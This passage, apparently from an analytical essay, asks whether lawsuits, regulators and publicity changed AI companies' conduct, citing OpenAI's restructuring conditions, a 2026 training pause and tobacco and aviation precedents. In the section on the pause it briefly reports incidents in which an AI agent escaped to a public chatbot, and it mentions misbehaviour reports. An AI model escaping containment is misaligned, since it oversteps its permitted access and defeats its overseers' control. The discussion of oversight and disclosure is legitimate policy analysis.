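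OpenAI has also changed its conduct under pressure from publicity and regulators rather than claimants. In February 2026 a newspaper revealed that, months before a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the company had flagged the suspected gunman's account without telling the police. Canadian regulators demanded changes, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with the country's police, Engadget reported. If publicity and regulators can bring about such changes without a judgment, they might also have brought about much of what followed the Raines' suit.

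It is also unclear how many teenagers the new features protect. Parental controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts, and an age limit works only if the company can tell who is underage. None of these measures slows the development of more capable models. Character.AI said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so even the ban cost it far less than a freeze on new models would cost a frontier developer.

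### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity and later created a for-profit company under the charity's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities' assets and could have sued to stop the plan.

In May 2025 OpenAI said the charity would stay in charge, and that it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. They allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October, on conditions that included several about safety:

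- The charity's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to stopping the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the charity's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

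The power to stop a release is closer to what people worried about catastrophe want than anything a court has ordered an AI company to do. The attorneys general obtained it because OpenAI needed their cooperation to raise money on the terms it wanted. Elon Musk was also suing to block OpenAI's conversion, but a federal judge had refused in March 2025 to halt it before trial. Former employees and charities had campaigned against the conversion too. OpenAI's explanation and the signed conditions both suggest that the attorneys general were the decisive influence and that Musk's suit added background pressure at most.

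Whether the conditions reduce risk depends on how willing the committee is to use its power. Its members belong to the organisation they are supposed to restrain, and outsiders do not see most of what they decide. The episode is also hard to repeat, because few other AI developers are controlled by a charity that needs official consent to change its structure.

### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI's pause in training is the change most relevant to catastrophic risk, but Florida's motion for an injunction came too late to have prompted it. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, and Florida filed the motion on Monday 28 September (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI's statement that Monday repeated what it had said on Friday. Florida may still have influenced the decision in other ways.

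The pause may have begun even earlier. Tom's Hardware reported that on the Friday, OpenAI said training, testing and tool use with its most capable models "remain paused". The site also called this the company's second pause in less than three months. The immediate cause was the incident in which an agent escaped to a public chatbot.

Other people were pressing OpenAI to slow down that month. A researcher who had also worked at OpenAI resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, said there was "a meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically in the very near term. The company's chief scientist called for broader interventions, and Sam Altman went to the UN Security Council. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* that OpenAI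 also scrapped a planned release at about the time of the motion.

Litigation may still have had some influence. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and a company already in court has more to lose from another escape. But an incident, the company's own alarm and public criticism are enough to explain the pause without the lawsuit. OpenAI's conduct may even have helped cause the litigation, since Florida built its motion on the company's incidents and its leaders' warnings.

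OpenAI gave no date for restarting. The motion's influence would be clearer if OpenAI accepted a condition for restarting that it had not offered before, such as approval by an independent body.

### Why the record is misleading

Researchers studying the effects of lawsuits mostly look at those that ended in a judgment. If AI companies privately settled the 60 strongest of 100 claims and changed their products, then won the other 40 in court, someone counting judgments would conclude that suing them never works, even though 60 claims had led to changes. Lawsuits can also look more effective than they are, because scholars and journalists write more about victories such as *Urgenda* than about obscure failures. This may have happened with the nuclear episodes.

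Settlements can also make it hard to tell whether a lawsuit changed a company's conduct. Character.AI and Google did not publish the terms of their January 2026 settlements with families, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies promised to change anything. Class actions are an exception because a judge has to approve the terms, so the public knows that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated books it had downloaded.

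The threat of a lawsuit may change a company's conduct without leaving any evidence. If a company's managers decide not to release a risky model because their lawyers advise against it, there is no case to count. Occasionally the effect of legal pressure is visible, as in two disputes over data centres where opponents changed what happened without winning a judgment. Setzer and Higham describe a challenge to a large data centre in Buckinghamshire, England, where the government admitted that it should not have approved the project without properly considering its environmental effects. In Pittsburg, California, opponents of another data centre settled in December 2025 for promises to use renewable energy and recycled water.

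Comparing whole countries avoids some of these problems but creates others. Iannuzzi's *From Court to Policy* assembled data on climate cases and the strictness of environmental policy in 64 countries from 1990 to 2023, excluding American cases. Even a strong correlation between the two would be hard to interpret, because the 2015 Paris Agreement may have encouraged both lawsuits and stricter policy. Policies tightened faster after 2015, and more than three-quarters of all climate cases date from that year or later. Countries whose voters care more about the environment will also tend to have more lawsuits and stricter laws.

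Experiments can separate cause from effect. In one that Iannuzzi describes, researchers told some members of a representative British sample about climate litigation and then asked about climate policy. Hearing about the litigation made no significant difference to their opinions. Setzer and Higham cite other research in which people accepted climate measures more readily when they heard that a court had required them to protect rights. Neither result shows how years of news coverage of a real case would affect public opinion.

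### Do lawsuits bring out information or suppress it?

Lawsuits can make facts public even when they achieve nothing else. Smokers and their families sued American tobacco companies for four decades with almost no success. In the 1990s, a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. These changed how researchers, journalists and legislators saw the industry, and helped bring about restrictions on smoking in many countries.

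Breast implants are a more ambiguous example. Lawsuits uncovered documents that the US Food and Drug Administration had not seen, and in 1992 the agency suspended most sales of silicone implants. Later research found no good evidence that the implants caused the immune diseases many claimants blamed on them, and the agency allowed them back in 2006. The documents showed that a manufacturer had concealed safety concerns, but not whether those concerns were correct. Internal messages from an AI company might likewise show that an engineer was worried without showing whether the worry was justified.

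Lawsuits could lead AI companies to write and publish less about safety. In September 2026, OpenAI posted six reports about its models misbehaving. The same month, Florida used the company's safety disclosures as evidence in its request for an injunction. A lawyer at a competing laboratory could reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer. Outside researchers would then learn less about how AI agents escape, which every developer needs to know.

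Cybersecurity offers some evidence that the threat of lawsuits can make companies more secretive. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential. Some tell the technical experts not to write a report, which leaves the company with less to hand over in a lawsuit but also makes it harder to learn from the breach. Setzer and Higham say that the risk of being sued has also contributed to large financial institutions withdrawing their climate commitments.

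Openness about mistakes does not always lead to more lawsuits. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. New claims fell by about a third, from roughly 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state too, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but the large increase in lawsuits that many doctors feared did not happen. An AI developer has less reason to expect the same result, because an attorney general seeking an injunction is less likely than a patient to accept an apology and compensation.

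Legislators can reduce the conflict by requiring reports, as California and New York have done, so that companies also face legal risk if they stay silent. They can also limit how claimants use what companies disclose. In American aviation, nobody can use the official accident investigators' report as evidence in a suit for damages, and pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA usually avoid a penalty. Claimants can still prove their case from the wreckage, the flight recorder and the airline's records. An equivalent rule for AI would stop claimants from using a company's published analysis of an escape as evidence, but courts could still examine the underlying logs.
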